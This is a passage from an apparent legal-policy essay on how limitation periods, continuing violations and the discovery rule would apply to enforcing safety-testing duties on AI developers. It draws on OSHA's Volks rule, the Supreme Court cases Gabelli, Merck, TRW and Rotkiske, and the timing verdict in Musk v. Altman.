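OSHA followed Garland's advice in *Clarification of Employer's Continuing Obligation To Make and Maintain an Accurate Record*, published on 19 December 2016. The rule kept the seven-day deadline but added that missing it "does not extinguish your continuing obligation" to make the record. The duty now lasted for the five years that employers had to keep the records. OSHA conceded that its old rules had been unclear but still thought the majority had misread the statute.

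Business groups complained that the new rule would in effect abolish the six-month limit and lead to cases over stale evidence. One mentioned a case where the employee who kept the records had died before the hearing. OSHA replied that medical and insurance records usually show whether an injury occurred, and the employer's log shows whether it recorded the injury. OSHA added that lost evidence would hurt it more than the employer, because it has to prove the violation. This reply is convincing for a missing record, but less so for a dispute over whether old tests were adequate.

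OSHA also argued that a missing record does harm for as long as it is missing. The United Steelworkers union told OSHA about a workplace where the safety committee noticed that the employer was not accurately recording cuts from one type of equipment. An employee using the same equipment later suffered an amputation. Accurate records might have revealed the danger in time. Reports about AI incidents might also reveal dangers in time, because other developers could use them to check their own models.

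The new rule took effect on 18 January 2017, two days before a change of president. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA’s Volks Rule Invalidated*, the White House objected to the rule's costs, and both houses of Congress rejected it on party-line votes. President Trump signed the repeal, *Public Law 115–21* (2017), on 3 April. OSHA's *Clarification of Employer's Continuing Obligation To Make and Maintain an Accurate Record* (2017) restored the old wording. The agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises one.

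The courts therefore never decided whether better wording would have been enough. An AI regulator could face the same obstacle if it tried to create a continuing duty under a statute that did not clearly allow one. A legislature can avoid the problem by writing the duty into the statute.

### Writing duties for AI developers

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March 2027 without testing it or filing a report, then tests it and files an accurate report on 1 June 2030. A regulator has two years to sue over each breach, and late discovery does not extend the limit. The regulator's final deadline depends on how the legislature worded the duty.

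| Duty as written | When the developer breaks it | Last day to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model before release | once, on 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2029 |
| Do not operate a model that has not been tested | every day until 31 May 2030 | 31 May 2032 |
| File a test report within 14 days of release | once, on 16 March 2027 | 16 March 2029 |
| Keep an accurate test report available while the model is on offer | every day until 31 May 2030 | 31 May 2032 |
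| Give the regulator accurate test records on request | when it fails to answer a request | two years after that failure |

"Test before release" resembles the construction permit in Illinois, and a court following Easterbrook would probably find a single breach on the day of release. But a rule that says "before" can sometimes be violated after the deadline. Garland gave the example of a rule requiring employers to train workers "prior to or at the time of" their first job involving asbestos. An employer can still violate that rule long afterwards, because the untrained worker is still exposed. A regulator could argue that the public is similarly exposed to an untested model. Writing "do not operate" would be safer, because it would not depend on that argument.

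Even "operate" may be too narrow. A developer that publishes a model's weights does not run the copies that other people download, so the duty might also need to cover offering the weights. "Deploy" is ambiguous, since it can mean launching a model or keeping it in service. The Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds leaves the meaning open. If "deploy" only means "launch", a company that discovers such risks a month after release has not broken that part of the pledge by leaving the model online.

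The same choice arises with reports. A duty to file by a deadline, like some of those in SB 53, resembles OSHA's seven-day rule. After *Volks*, a developer could argue that it broke such a duty only once and that the time to sue has expired. A duty to keep an accurate report available is closer to the rule OSHA tried to write in 2016. It would require a developer that discovers in 2028 that a 2027 test was faulty to correct its report, which a simple filing duty might not.

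The last duty in the table comes from another of OSHA's arguments, that an employer's duty to provide accurate records arises when an inspector asks for them. Under this duty, a developer could not escape by staying silent until the original deadline was too old to enforce. But the regulator would control when the time limit for enforcement began, so the legislature should limit how long developers must keep the records. Otherwise, a regulator could ask in 2045 for test records from 2027.

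A continuing duty also needs a way for the violator to end the violation. Tennessee's rules let an owner get the missing permit later, and OSHA's 2016 rule let an employer add the missing record. But a developer that missed a test required before release can't make it up by testing the model later. If a legislature made that failure a daily violation, the developer could stop the violations only by withdrawing the model, even if it had since tested the model thoroughly.

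### Penalties that grow every day

The main objection to counting each day as a separate breach is that one mistake can lead to an enormous penalty. At Bull Run, the groups sought penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, and the maximum rose to $27,500 in January 1997. If the plant ran every day in the five years before the suit, a single missing permit could have cost TVA up to $49 million. The trial court eventually found that the work didn't need a permit.

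The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Parks Conservation Association, et al. v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2007) raised a related objection, that treating an obligation as ongoing defeats the purpose of a time limit. The Chamber asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused. The Chamber had a point, because a plant that runs for 40 years without its permit can be sued at any time in that period. But the size of the claim does not keep growing, since the court allowed penalties only for the five years before the suit.

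A company can also stop the count by complying. Under OSHA's 2016 rule, an employer that recorded an injury on the thirtieth day ended the violation on that day, and OSHA then had six months to cite it. The daily figure in the Clean Air Act is a maximum, and judges can set a lower penalty after considering the company's good faith and the seriousness of the violation. A fine for a single breach can be too small to matter. Volks's $13,300 for 171 violations came to about $78 each, which may be less than keeping proper records would cost.

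These replies are strong when the developer knows what it has to do and is putting it off. They are much weaker when the rule is unclear, as it was for the power plants, because a company that guesses wrong in good faith may not learn of its mistake until the penalties have been growing for years.

One solution is to start daily fines only when the regulator notifies the company. Suppose that the fine for operating an untested model is $100,000 a day and that the regulator sues on 1 June 2030, the day the developer finally tests it. Two years of daily fines come to $73 million. If the fines had started with a notice on 1 March 2030, they would come to $9.2 million. But the developer would then have run an untested model for three years without being fined, so the legislature would also need a fixed fine for the original breach, large enough that developers would not wait for the notice before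 testing.

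## Late discovery and the Gabelli fraud case

Outsiders could see the power plants in the permit cases operating, but they can't see that a developer has skipped a safety test. The discovery rule gives claimants more time to sue over hidden wrongs like this, but federal courts do not apply it to every claim.

### How the discovery rule works

Courts first applied the discovery rule to fraud. In 1875, the Supreme Court reasoned that without the rule, a law meant to prevent fraud could end up protecting it, because a successful deception keeps the victim from suing in time. Courts later extended the rule to some other hidden injuries, such as diseases that appear years after exposure to a chemical.

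The Supreme Court explained the steps in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Reynolds* (2010). In March 2000, Merck announced a study of its painkiller Vioxx in which about 4 in 1,000 patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 1 in 1,000 taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, which would mean that Vioxx was not causing the difference. In September 2001, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a letter calling Merck's marketing "false, lacking in fair balance, or otherwise misleading". Investors sued on 6 November 2003, alleging that Merck had promoted the naproxen explanation knowing it was false.

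The investors had two years to sue from "the discovery of the facts constituting the violation", so they were too late if that period had begun before 6 November 2001. Merck argued that the study, the FDA's letter and several lawsuits by patients had given them ample reason to investigate by then.

A court applying the rule must first identify the facts that the claimant has to discover. Securities fraud requires intent to deceive, so the justices held that the investors had to discover facts showing intent as well as a false statement. The clock starts when the claimant learns these facts or when a reasonably diligent claimant would have learned them, whichever is earlier.

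A claimant is usually on inquiry notice, with reason to investigate, before either date. Some courts start the limitation period then, but the justices held that this statute did not allow it. Suppose a newspaper reports on 1 March 2028 that a developer may have shortened its tests, and a diligent investigation would take six months. With a two-year limit, the deadline would be 1 March 2030 if the period started at inquiry notice, and 1 September 2030 under *Merck*. A claimant who ignores the newspaper report has the same deadline as one who investigates.

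The investors won on this point. The FDA had called the naproxen explanation possible, so investors could learn little from its letter about whether Merck knew the explanation was false. The *Wall Street Journal* did not report on internal emails about the heart risks until November 2004, a year after the investors sued.

A claimant doesn't get extra time to learn the law. 600 Camp's *What does the discovery rule require?* (2014) describes a man who argued that he could not have discovered a violation of credit-reporting law until he researched the statute. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, he received the credit report in 2009 and did the research in 2011. A federal appeals court rejected his argument because it would have let claimants extend the time limit indefinitely.

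### One favoured investor and a late lawsuit

*Gabelli v. SEC* concerned market timing in a mutual fund. A fund usually prices its shares once a day, and if it owns foreign stocks, the price may reflect markets that closed hours earlier. A trader who buys at the outdated price and sells soon after can profit at the expense of the fund's long-term investors. The practice is legal, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that two managers had secretly let only one investor do it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Holds in Gabelli That Clock Starts When Fraud Is Complete* (2013).

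The managers were Bruce Alpert and Marc Gabelli of Gabelli Funds, which advised the fund. According to the ABA Journal, the SEC alleged that the favoured investor had promised to invest in a Gabelli hedge fund in return. The agency also accused the two men of deliberately misleading the fund's board and shareholders (Oyez, 2012). Both denied wrongdoing.

The alleged market timing scheme ran from 1999 to August 2002, and the SEC sued on 24 April 2008. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2462, gives agencies five years from the date a claim "first accrued" to seek a civil penalty. If the SEC's claim accrued when the scheme ended, the agency sued about eight months late. Under a discovery rule, the suit was on time unless the SEC should have uncovered the fraud before 24 April 2003.

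The trial judge dismissed the claims for penalties, and an appeals court restored them because the SEC was alleging fraud. On 27 February 2013, all nine justices ruled for Alpert and Gabelli. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a claim ordinarily accrues when the wrong is complete and the plaintiff can sue. The discovery rule was an exception for victims who might not know they had been defrauded. According to JD Supra's summary of the reasoning, the exception did not cover the SEC because the agency's "very purpose" is to root out fraud and it has extensive powers to do so.

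Roberts gave other reasons that would apply even to an agency with weaker powers. Penalties punish defendants instead of compensating victims, and a defendant should not remain exposed to punishment for an uncertain time. It is also hard to say when an agency with hundreds of employees "knew" something, especially since it can often keep its internal documents out of court.

The National Law Journal noted that the decision affected much more than securities law, because the five-year limit covers penalty cases by agencies across the federal government. A lawyer who had filed a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Washington Post that the government had waited a decade or more to sue in "a spate of cases" under the Clean Air Act. A discovery rule would have made such delays easier to defend.

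### Ten years to recover profits

The SEC can also ask a court for disgorgement, an order to hand over illegal profits. In 2017, the Supreme Court applied the five-year limit to those claims too. Congress changed this limit, effective 1 January 2021. Burr & Forman's *Congressional Override Grants SEC 10-Year Statutory Disgorgement Remedy* quotes the new law, which allows ten years when the violation requires intent to deceive and five years otherwise. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the SEC also has ten years to seek injunctions and industry bans, whether or not the violation requires intent. Congress did not change the five-year limit on penalties.

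If the law had applied in 2002, the SEC could have sought profits from the alleged scheme until August 2012, as long as it proved intent. Congress achieved this without a discovery rule. Both periods start on "the latest date of the violation", so a court can work out the deadline without asking what the SEC knew.

A drawback of a longer fixed period is that an agency may use the extra time. The law firm Haynes Boone predicted that SEC staff would spend longer on investigations and might add fraud charges to get the ten-year limit.

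In June 2026, the Supreme Court made disgorgement easier to obtain by holding that the SEC does not have to prove that investors lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). A legislature could create a similar remedy for broken safety commitments, since skipping a test can save a developer money even if nobody is hurt.

### When federal courts read the rule into a statute

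The Supreme Court case *TRW Inc. v. Andrews* (2001) began when a receptionist copied Adelaide Andrews's details from a form at a doctor's office and tried to open credit accounts with them. In response, the credit-reporting company TRW released Andrews's file four times between July 1994 and January 1995. Andrews learned of this on 31 May 1995 and sued on 21 October 1996. The time limit was two years from the date on which "liability arises", so without a discovery rule she was too late to sue over the first two releases, missing the deadline for the second by 24 days.

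The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's assumption that every federal time limit includes a discovery rule unless Congress expressly says otherwise. It had recognised such a rule only for fraud or concealment, latent disease and medical malpractice, and Congress had already included a narrow exception in this statute. If a company wilfully misrepresented information that the law required it to disclose to the consumer, the two years ran from the discovery of the misrepresentation. A general discovery rule would have made that exception almost redundant.

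In a separate opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Antonin Scalia went further and called the general discovery rule "bad wine of recent vintage". He would have limited it to the old exception for fraud and to statutes in which Congress had provided for it.

The Supreme Court majority quoted that phrase with approval in *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019). A debt collector had sued Kevin Rotkiske and sent the court papers to an address where he no longer lived. Someone else accepted them, and the collector won by default in 2009. Rotkiske said he found out about the judgment in September 2014, when he was refused a mortgage, and he sued the collector the following June. But the law gave him one year from when "the violation occurs", which the justices read as the date it happened, not the date he discovered it.

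| Case | Who sued | When the statute starts the clock | Did the Court apply a discovery rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRW* (2001) | a consumer | when "liability arises", with an exception for wilful misrepresentation | no |
| *Merck* (2010) | investors | on discovery of the facts, with a five-year outer limit | yes |
| *Gabelli* (2013) | the SEC | when the claim "first accrued" | no |
| *Rotkiske* (2019) | a debtor | when "the violation occurs" | no, but it left open an exception for fraud |

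Lawyers disagreed about how much *Rotkiske* had settled. Jones Day (2019), which represented the debt collector's side, thought the Court had finally rejected a general discovery rule. D'Onfro, in *A very narrow decision to start the term*, expected little effect even on debt-collection cases, because later claimants could still raise the fraud exception that the plaintiff, Rotkiske, had not properly raised. Jones Day is more convincing about ordinary claims, since the majority refused to add a discovery provision that Congress left out. But a developer that had deceived a claimant could not safely rely on the decision.

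Congress can override these rulings. In December 2003, it rewrote the time limit at issue in *TRW* to let consumers sue within two years of discovering a violation, but no more than five years after it occurred. Under the new wording, Andrews would have sued in time over all four releases. A legislature that wants a discovery rule for AI safety commitments should therefore write one into the statute.

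### Concealment and outer limits

Late discovery concerns what the claimant could have known, so a claimant can use the discovery rule even against a company that simply kept quiet. To rely on concealment, which concerns what the defendant did to hide the violation, the claimant generally has to show that the company misled people or had a duty to speak.

A discovery rule for fraud and equitable tolling can also affect the clock differently. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained in her *Rotkiske* dissent that the discovery rule determines when the clock starts, while tolling stops a clock already running. Suppose a developer skips a required test on 1 March 2027, under a two-year limit. A year later, a regulator asks for the results and the developer sends forged ones. The forgery comes to light on 1 March 2030.

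If the forgery only pauses the time limit, one year of it has already been used, so the regulator has until 1 March 2031 to sue. A discovery rule would give the regulator two full years, until 1 March 2032. If the developer had kept quiet and the statute had no discovery rule, the deadline would have been 1 March 2029.

The time limit for suing can keep running even when a defendant hasn't made a disclosure that the law requires. In *Credit Suisse v. Simmonds* (2012), a case about recovering insiders' trading profits, a lower court had paused the two-year limit until the insider filed a required report. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because it would pause the limit even for a claimant who already knew, or should have known, the facts. By analogy, if a regulator learned from an employee that a developer had skipped a safety test, the developer's failure to publish a safety report might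 not give the regulator extra time to sue.

An outer limit can bar a claim even if the plaintiff discovered the violation late or the defendant concealed it. In a 2017 case brought by California's public pension fund, the Supreme Court held that courts could not pause the three-year outer limit on claims over false statements in securities offerings. If the same kind of limit applied to the forged test results, the last day to sue would be 1 March 2030, the day the forgery came to light.

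In *Merck*, the Supreme Court treated the outer limit as reassurance for companies worried about very old claims. The limit does give them certainty, but it gives the most protection to a company whose lies go undetected until the period ends. A legislature could reduce that advantage by setting a longer outer limit for deliberate deception, much as Congress did for disgorgement.

### The cost of arguing about knowledge

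The discovery rule can make a dispute about timing almost as complicated as the dispute about the alleged wrong. The Merck investors sued in November 2003, and the Supreme Court did not decide until April 2010 that they had sued in time. By then, no court had decided whether Merck had deceived them.

Merck had argued that judges could not reliably determine when a hypothetical diligent investor would have found the necessary facts. The justices replied that courts had long answered such questions. That shows judges can do it, but not that the litigation is cheap or its outcome predictable. In the same case, the trial judge thought the investors should have acted by October 2001, and two of the three appeals judges disagreed.

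Scalia thought the securities statute started the clock only when the investors actually discovered the facts. Under that rule, courts would not have to decide what an imaginary investor would have discovered, but the parties would still have to argue about who knew what. The rule would also reward claimants for not investigating. If the claimant were an AI regulator, a developer would probably demand its emails, meeting notes and complaints from the public to show that someone on the staff knew earlier.

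Another criticism of the discovery rule is that it weakens the incentive to investigate promptly. There is a fairly good answer to this for private claimants, because the limitation period also starts when a diligent person would have found the facts, even if the claimant hasn't found them. That test is harder to apply to agencies. A court can judge what a careful investor would have read, but it would struggle to decide which of several hundred possible investigations an agency with 20 staff should have opened first.

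Without a discovery rule, however, a developer benefits from every month it keeps a breach secret, and how much it benefits depends on the length of the limitations period. In the example of the shrinking tests, a regulator with a two-year limit could pursue only two of the six short tests if the court followed *Gabelli*'s reasoning and applied no discovery rule. With a five-year limit, the regulator could pursue all six without any argument about what it knew, because the first short test took place less than four years before the suit.

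### Whether agencies can investigate AI developers

In *Gabelli*, the Supreme Court assumed that an agency can find violations if it looks. That was plausible for the SEC, which can inspect investment advisers' records, order witnesses to testify and reward people who report fraud. It is much less plausible for an agency that learns about AI models mainly from what developers publish. A state attorney general, such as the one who enforces California's SB 53, can usually demand documents, but first has to know what to ask for.

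Developers' internal use of models is especially hard to investigate. A company may use a model for months to write code or run experiments before outsiders learn that the model exists. Staff can report such use, but an agency that depends on them learns only what they choose to report.

Some failures are hidden from the developer too. Anthropic was late to notice the eleven-month gap in its filters for dangerous content, and an agency with ordinary powers to request documents would probably not have found it sooner. *Gabelli*'s reasoning about an agency's purpose doesn't help much when nobody has yet recognised the violation.

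Despite these difficulties, AI regulators may not need a discovery rule. A legislature could instead give them regular access to test records and a fixed period of five years or more to bring a case. The known cases suggest that this would often be enough. Reports that OpenAI had withheld computing power from its Superalignment team appeared within a year of the 20% pledge, and Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters about a year after it opened. But these examples are biased towards secrets that came out quickly, because they exclude any that are still hidden.

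*Gabelli* also interprets a federal statute, so it does not bind a state legislature writing its own penalties. It leaves in place any discovery rules in the statutes that private claimants sue under. Shareholders who accuse a listed AI company of lying about its safety tests can use the rule from *Merck*. California also counts its time limit for fraud from discovery, which became important in *Musk v. Altman*.

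### Vague disclosures

Developers publish much about their testing, and a published fact can start the limitations period. Suppose the developer that had promised 12 weeks of testing wrote "we have streamlined our evaluation process" in its July 2027 model card instead of saying that it had tested for 11 weeks. A careful reader might suspect that the testing had been shortened but could not know.

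In *TRW*, the Supreme Court said that a suspicious event puts a claimant on inquiry notice only if a reasonable investigation would have revealed the injury. Whether the vague sentence should start the limitations period would therefore depend on what the claimant could have learned by asking about it. A customer whose questions went unanswered would have learned nothing, but a regulator with the power to demand the records could have had the figure within weeks, so the case for starting the period is stronger for the regulator. This creates an awkward incentive, because gaining investigative powers may reduce the time a regulator has to sue.

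The start of the limitations period also depends on the type of claim. The FDA's letter did not start the period in *Merck* because the investors had to discover an intent to deceive. If a regulator has to prove only that a developer broke a testing promise, a credible report of an 11-week test would be enough to start it, even if the report did not include the reason.

Developers would object that a regulator could always call an inconvenient disclosure too vague. Some would be right, since a model card can run to hundreds of pages and no company can predict which details a reader will find important. But a developer can solve this problem with little effort by stating what it promised and what it did. Putting that statement on page 180 would still publish the facts, although a court might doubt that a diligent customer would have found them.

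A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by starting the limitation period when the developer sends the regulator a notice that names the commitment and describes the departure from it. For breaches without a notice, it could set an outer limit of five years. If the hypothetical developer reported its 11-week test on 1 July 2027, it could not face a suit over it after 1 July 2029. If it said nothing, or published only the sentence about streamlining, it could face a suit until 1 July 2032.

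## Musk v. Altman and OpenAI's change of structure

In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, had to decide when Elon Musk should have realised that OpenAI was, as he saw it, abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million. He sued on 5 August 2024, and the jury found that he had waited too long. His case, *Musk v. Altman*, concerned the company's structure, not its safety testing. But Musk suspected something early and learned important details late, and many people would have the same difficulty in challenging gradual drift.

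### From nonprofit to capped profit

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts in an order of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed that it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person" and would seek to make its technology open source. Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020.

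By 2017, the founders feared they would need far more money than donors could supply. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. On 20 September, Musk told the others to start something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

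Musk's lawyers later obtained Brockman's private notes. After a meeting on 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they converted three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert without Musk. In January 2018, he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would do its best to remain a nonprofit. The notes are stronger evidence against later assurances like this one than against the one he gave in September, before he wrote them.

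Musk left OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018. Altman sent him a summary of terms for a new for-profit company that August and a draft announcement on 6 March 2019, and Musk answered neither. On 11 March, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary that limited how much investors could earn. After the press covered it, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary.

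The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk two important details. The first was that OpenAI set the profit cap "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had reached it. The second was that OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the new company. Altman had written to Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit".

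Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with a right to profits of up to $20 billion. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment to OpenAI the same month. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with profits limited to $12 billion, and $10 billion in January 2023. The profit limit on the 2023 investment started at $60 billion and was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025.

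OpenAI changed its structure again in 2025, after Musk had sued, by turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit foundation owns about 27% of the corporation and Microsoft owns 26%, according to California Insider. OpenAI's leaders say the foundation still controls the corporation.

### The order of January 2026

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule for it without a trial, arguing in part that Musk had sued too late. It said he had been on inquiry notice since 2017, when, according to his own testimony, he began to suspect that OpenAI was swindling him. Even if he was not, it argued, he knew the main terms of the new structure by 2019.

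Musk answered that OpenAI had changed "gradually, and by a matter of degrees", and that he therefore could not have discovered the full extent of the wrong until 2023. He called its public disclosures "bare bones" and the profit cap "illusory".

Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. At that stage, a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion and ask whether any important fact is still in dispute. She held that Musk's suspicion in 2017 did not prove that he knew he could not trust the assurances, because Altman and Brockman had then reassured him and he had continued to pay OpenAI's rent. The two sides also disagreed about how much he could have found out in 2019. The order therefore decided only that a jury could reasonably believe Musk about the timing.

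The judge also left open whether Musk had any promise to enforce. Under the law of charitable trusts, someone who gives money for a specific purpose can create a binding duty to use it that way, but a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, while OpenAI said he attached no conditions. The judge had earlier refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

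### The trial and the verdict

Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, the judge let him drop his claims for fraud and constructive fraud, according to *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's, 2026). To prove fraud, he would have had to show that he reasonably relied on assurances he also said he had doubted. He kept his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). He also accused Microsoft of assisting the breach of trust.

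Fortune (2026) reported that Musk sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, a return to nonprofit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts. The jury had an advisory role, and Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules* (2026) reported that the judge ruled on 31 March that the demand for money was equitable, a type of claim that judges usually decide.

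The cut-off date was 5 August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, which had a three-year limit, and 5 August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim, which had a two-year limit. For the claim against Microsoft, it was 14 November 2021, three years before Musk filed his amended complaint.

The jury had to take two steps for each claim. First, according to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), OpenAI had to prove that the alleged harm occurred before the cut-off date. If OpenAI proved this, Musk could still be in time by showing that, before that date, he had not discovered the harm, knew no facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it, and could not have discovered such facts with reasonable diligence.

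Musk tried to meet this test by distinguishing the structure he had been told about from the one he was suing over. He testified that a capped-profit company "hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal", and that after his remark about Microsoft in 2020, Altman texted him that OpenAI was keeping to its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that, in his account, the breach was not complete, or at least he did not know of it, until the 2023 investment removed the profit caps. The 2023 agreement did contain a limit, but it rises by 20% a year, doubling about every four years, so it restrains profits less and less.

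OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's own messages and evidence of how much he had known to argue both that his claims were late and that they had no merit. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, and his colleague Sarah Eddy told The American Lawyer (2026) that they had presented the two points as one argument. If Musk had discussed a for-profit OpenAI and wanted to control it himself, then he knew early that it might stop being a pure nonprofit, and he had probably not made his gifts on condition that it stay one.

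On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. The verdict form had eight questions, starting with the time limit. Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors had to skip the remaining questions once they found both claims late. They therefore did not decide the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's other defences of unreasonable delay (laches) and misconduct by Musk.

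Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, which quotes Reuters.

### What the jury left undecided

Savitt told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision" but a substantive one, because it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the time limit a technical defence and pointed out that the jury made no finding on breach of trust. Molo is right about what the jury decided. It did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether anyone promised him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, or whether OpenAI broke such a promise. It also did not have to decide why Musk waited. OpenAI denies having promised to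 remain a nonprofit forever, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Savitt has a point, though, that deciding what Musk knew required the jury to examine much of the underlying dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each and Microsoft eight hours to present their cases, with no separate trial on timing. Deadlines for filing suit are supposed to spare courts from hearing old disputes, but the court heard nearly all of this one before Musk's claims failed for being filed too late.

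The verdict does not give a date on which Musk should have known. The jurors may have chosen 2017, when he suspected a swindle, or 2019, when OpenAI announced the new company. Or they may have thought his public remark in September 2020 was the first clear sign. For the charitable trust claim, they only had to place the date before 5 August 2021.

Molo said he planned to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by evidence. Musk may have a better chance with a question of law, which an appeals court would examine afresh, such as whether the judge should have told the jury about separate accrual.

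### The 2023 investment as a new breach

Musk asked for separate accrual, which California calls "continuous accrual." The judge rejected this theory before the trial because it would have allowed charitable donors to sue indefinitely, according to *To Bolster OpenAI Lawsuit, Musk Offers to Donate All Damages*. She declined to instruct the jury on it.

Her concern is understandable, because a charity's duty to use a gift properly may never end, so someone who gave money in 2016 could sue over what the charity did in 2056. But the donor could challenge only recent breaches, and a charity that kept its promises would have committed none, though it might still have to spend money defending itself against weak claims. The theory also stretches the California precedents on recurring payments, because OpenAI had no regular schedule for deciding whether to remain a nonprofit.

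Musk's argument that the breach was incomplete until 2023 is closer to the continuing-violation doctrine, which would have brought every step since 2019 into the case. But in January the judge treated the gradual change as relevant to discovery, not as a reason to join the steps into one wrong. The doctrine might not have helped him anyway. The Supreme Court of California had refused to apply it for the copy-shop owner, who recorded each overcharge, and Musk had similarly responded to OpenAI's new company and its Microsoft licence as they happened.

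The choice of starting event greatly affects the charitable trust claim, as the table shows. Each row assumes that the three-year limit ran from that row's event alone.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Time to sue ended | Suit of 5 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk suspects a swindle | September 2017 | September 2020 | almost four years late |
| OpenAI announces the capped-profit company | 11 March 2019 | 11 March 2022 | almost two and a half years late |
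| Microsoft invests $1 billion | July 2019 | July 2022 | just over two years late |
| Musk calls OpenAI "essentially captured" | September 2020 | September 2023 | more than ten months late |
| Microsoft invests $2 billion | March 2021 | March 2024 | more than four months late |
| Microsoft invests $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 | in time |

If the court had treated the 2023 investment as a new breach, Musk's main claim would have been within the time limit, whatever he had suspected in 2017 or known in 2019. The jury would then have had to decide whether there was a trust and whether the investment violated it.

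OpenAI would have replied that the investment was a larger version of an arrangement Musk already knew about. Microsoft's maximum return had fallen from 20 times its investment under the 2019 agreement to six times under the 2021 agreement and, initially, the 2023 agreement. The for-profit company had also held nearly all of OpenAI's intellectual property since soon after it was created. On this view, the decisive change came in 2019 and the later investments were its effects, much as the Supreme Court majority in *Ledbetter* treated smaller paychecks as the effects of earlier pay decisions.

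Musk's reply would have some force because, although the consequences of the 2019 structure could continue without a new decision, someone at OpenAI had to agree to take another $10 billion, give Microsoft more rights over OpenAI's technology and let the profit limit grow each year. If a charity sells one painting in 2019 and another in 2023, the second sale is a separate act even if the buyer is the same. The argument for a new breach is fairly good for the expanded rights and the growing profit limit, but weak for the existence of a for-profit company, which Musk himself said was compatible with the mission.

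A new breach would probably not have made the unjust enrichment claim timely. OpenAI argued that a claim to recover payments accrues no later than the last payment, which Musk made on 14 September 2020. Under that rule, the two-year limitations period ended in September 2022, and OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft in January 2023 could not restart it. Musk needed the discovery rule for this claim, and the jury did not accept that he qualified.

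Separate accrual would also have reduced what Musk could win. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, but a claim limited to the 2023 investment would have required an estimate of what that investment added. The court would have had less reason to reverse the 2019 transfer of staff and technology, because any claim over that transfer would still have been too late. Musk would also have had to overcome OpenAI's closing argument, reported in KTVU's *Live updates*, that any trust ended when he stopped giving in September 2020. That argument seems doubtful, since a hospital is not normally free to sell a wing just because the donor who paid for it has stopped giving.

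### Suspecting early and understanding late

California's discovery rule disadvantages someone in Musk's position because suspicion can be enough to start the limitations period. Under a rule like the one in *Merck*, which requires more than suspicion, Musk might have argued that even a diligent investigation in 2019 would not have uncovered Brockman's notes or the full transfer of assets. He would still have needed to explain why he did not ask about the transfer.

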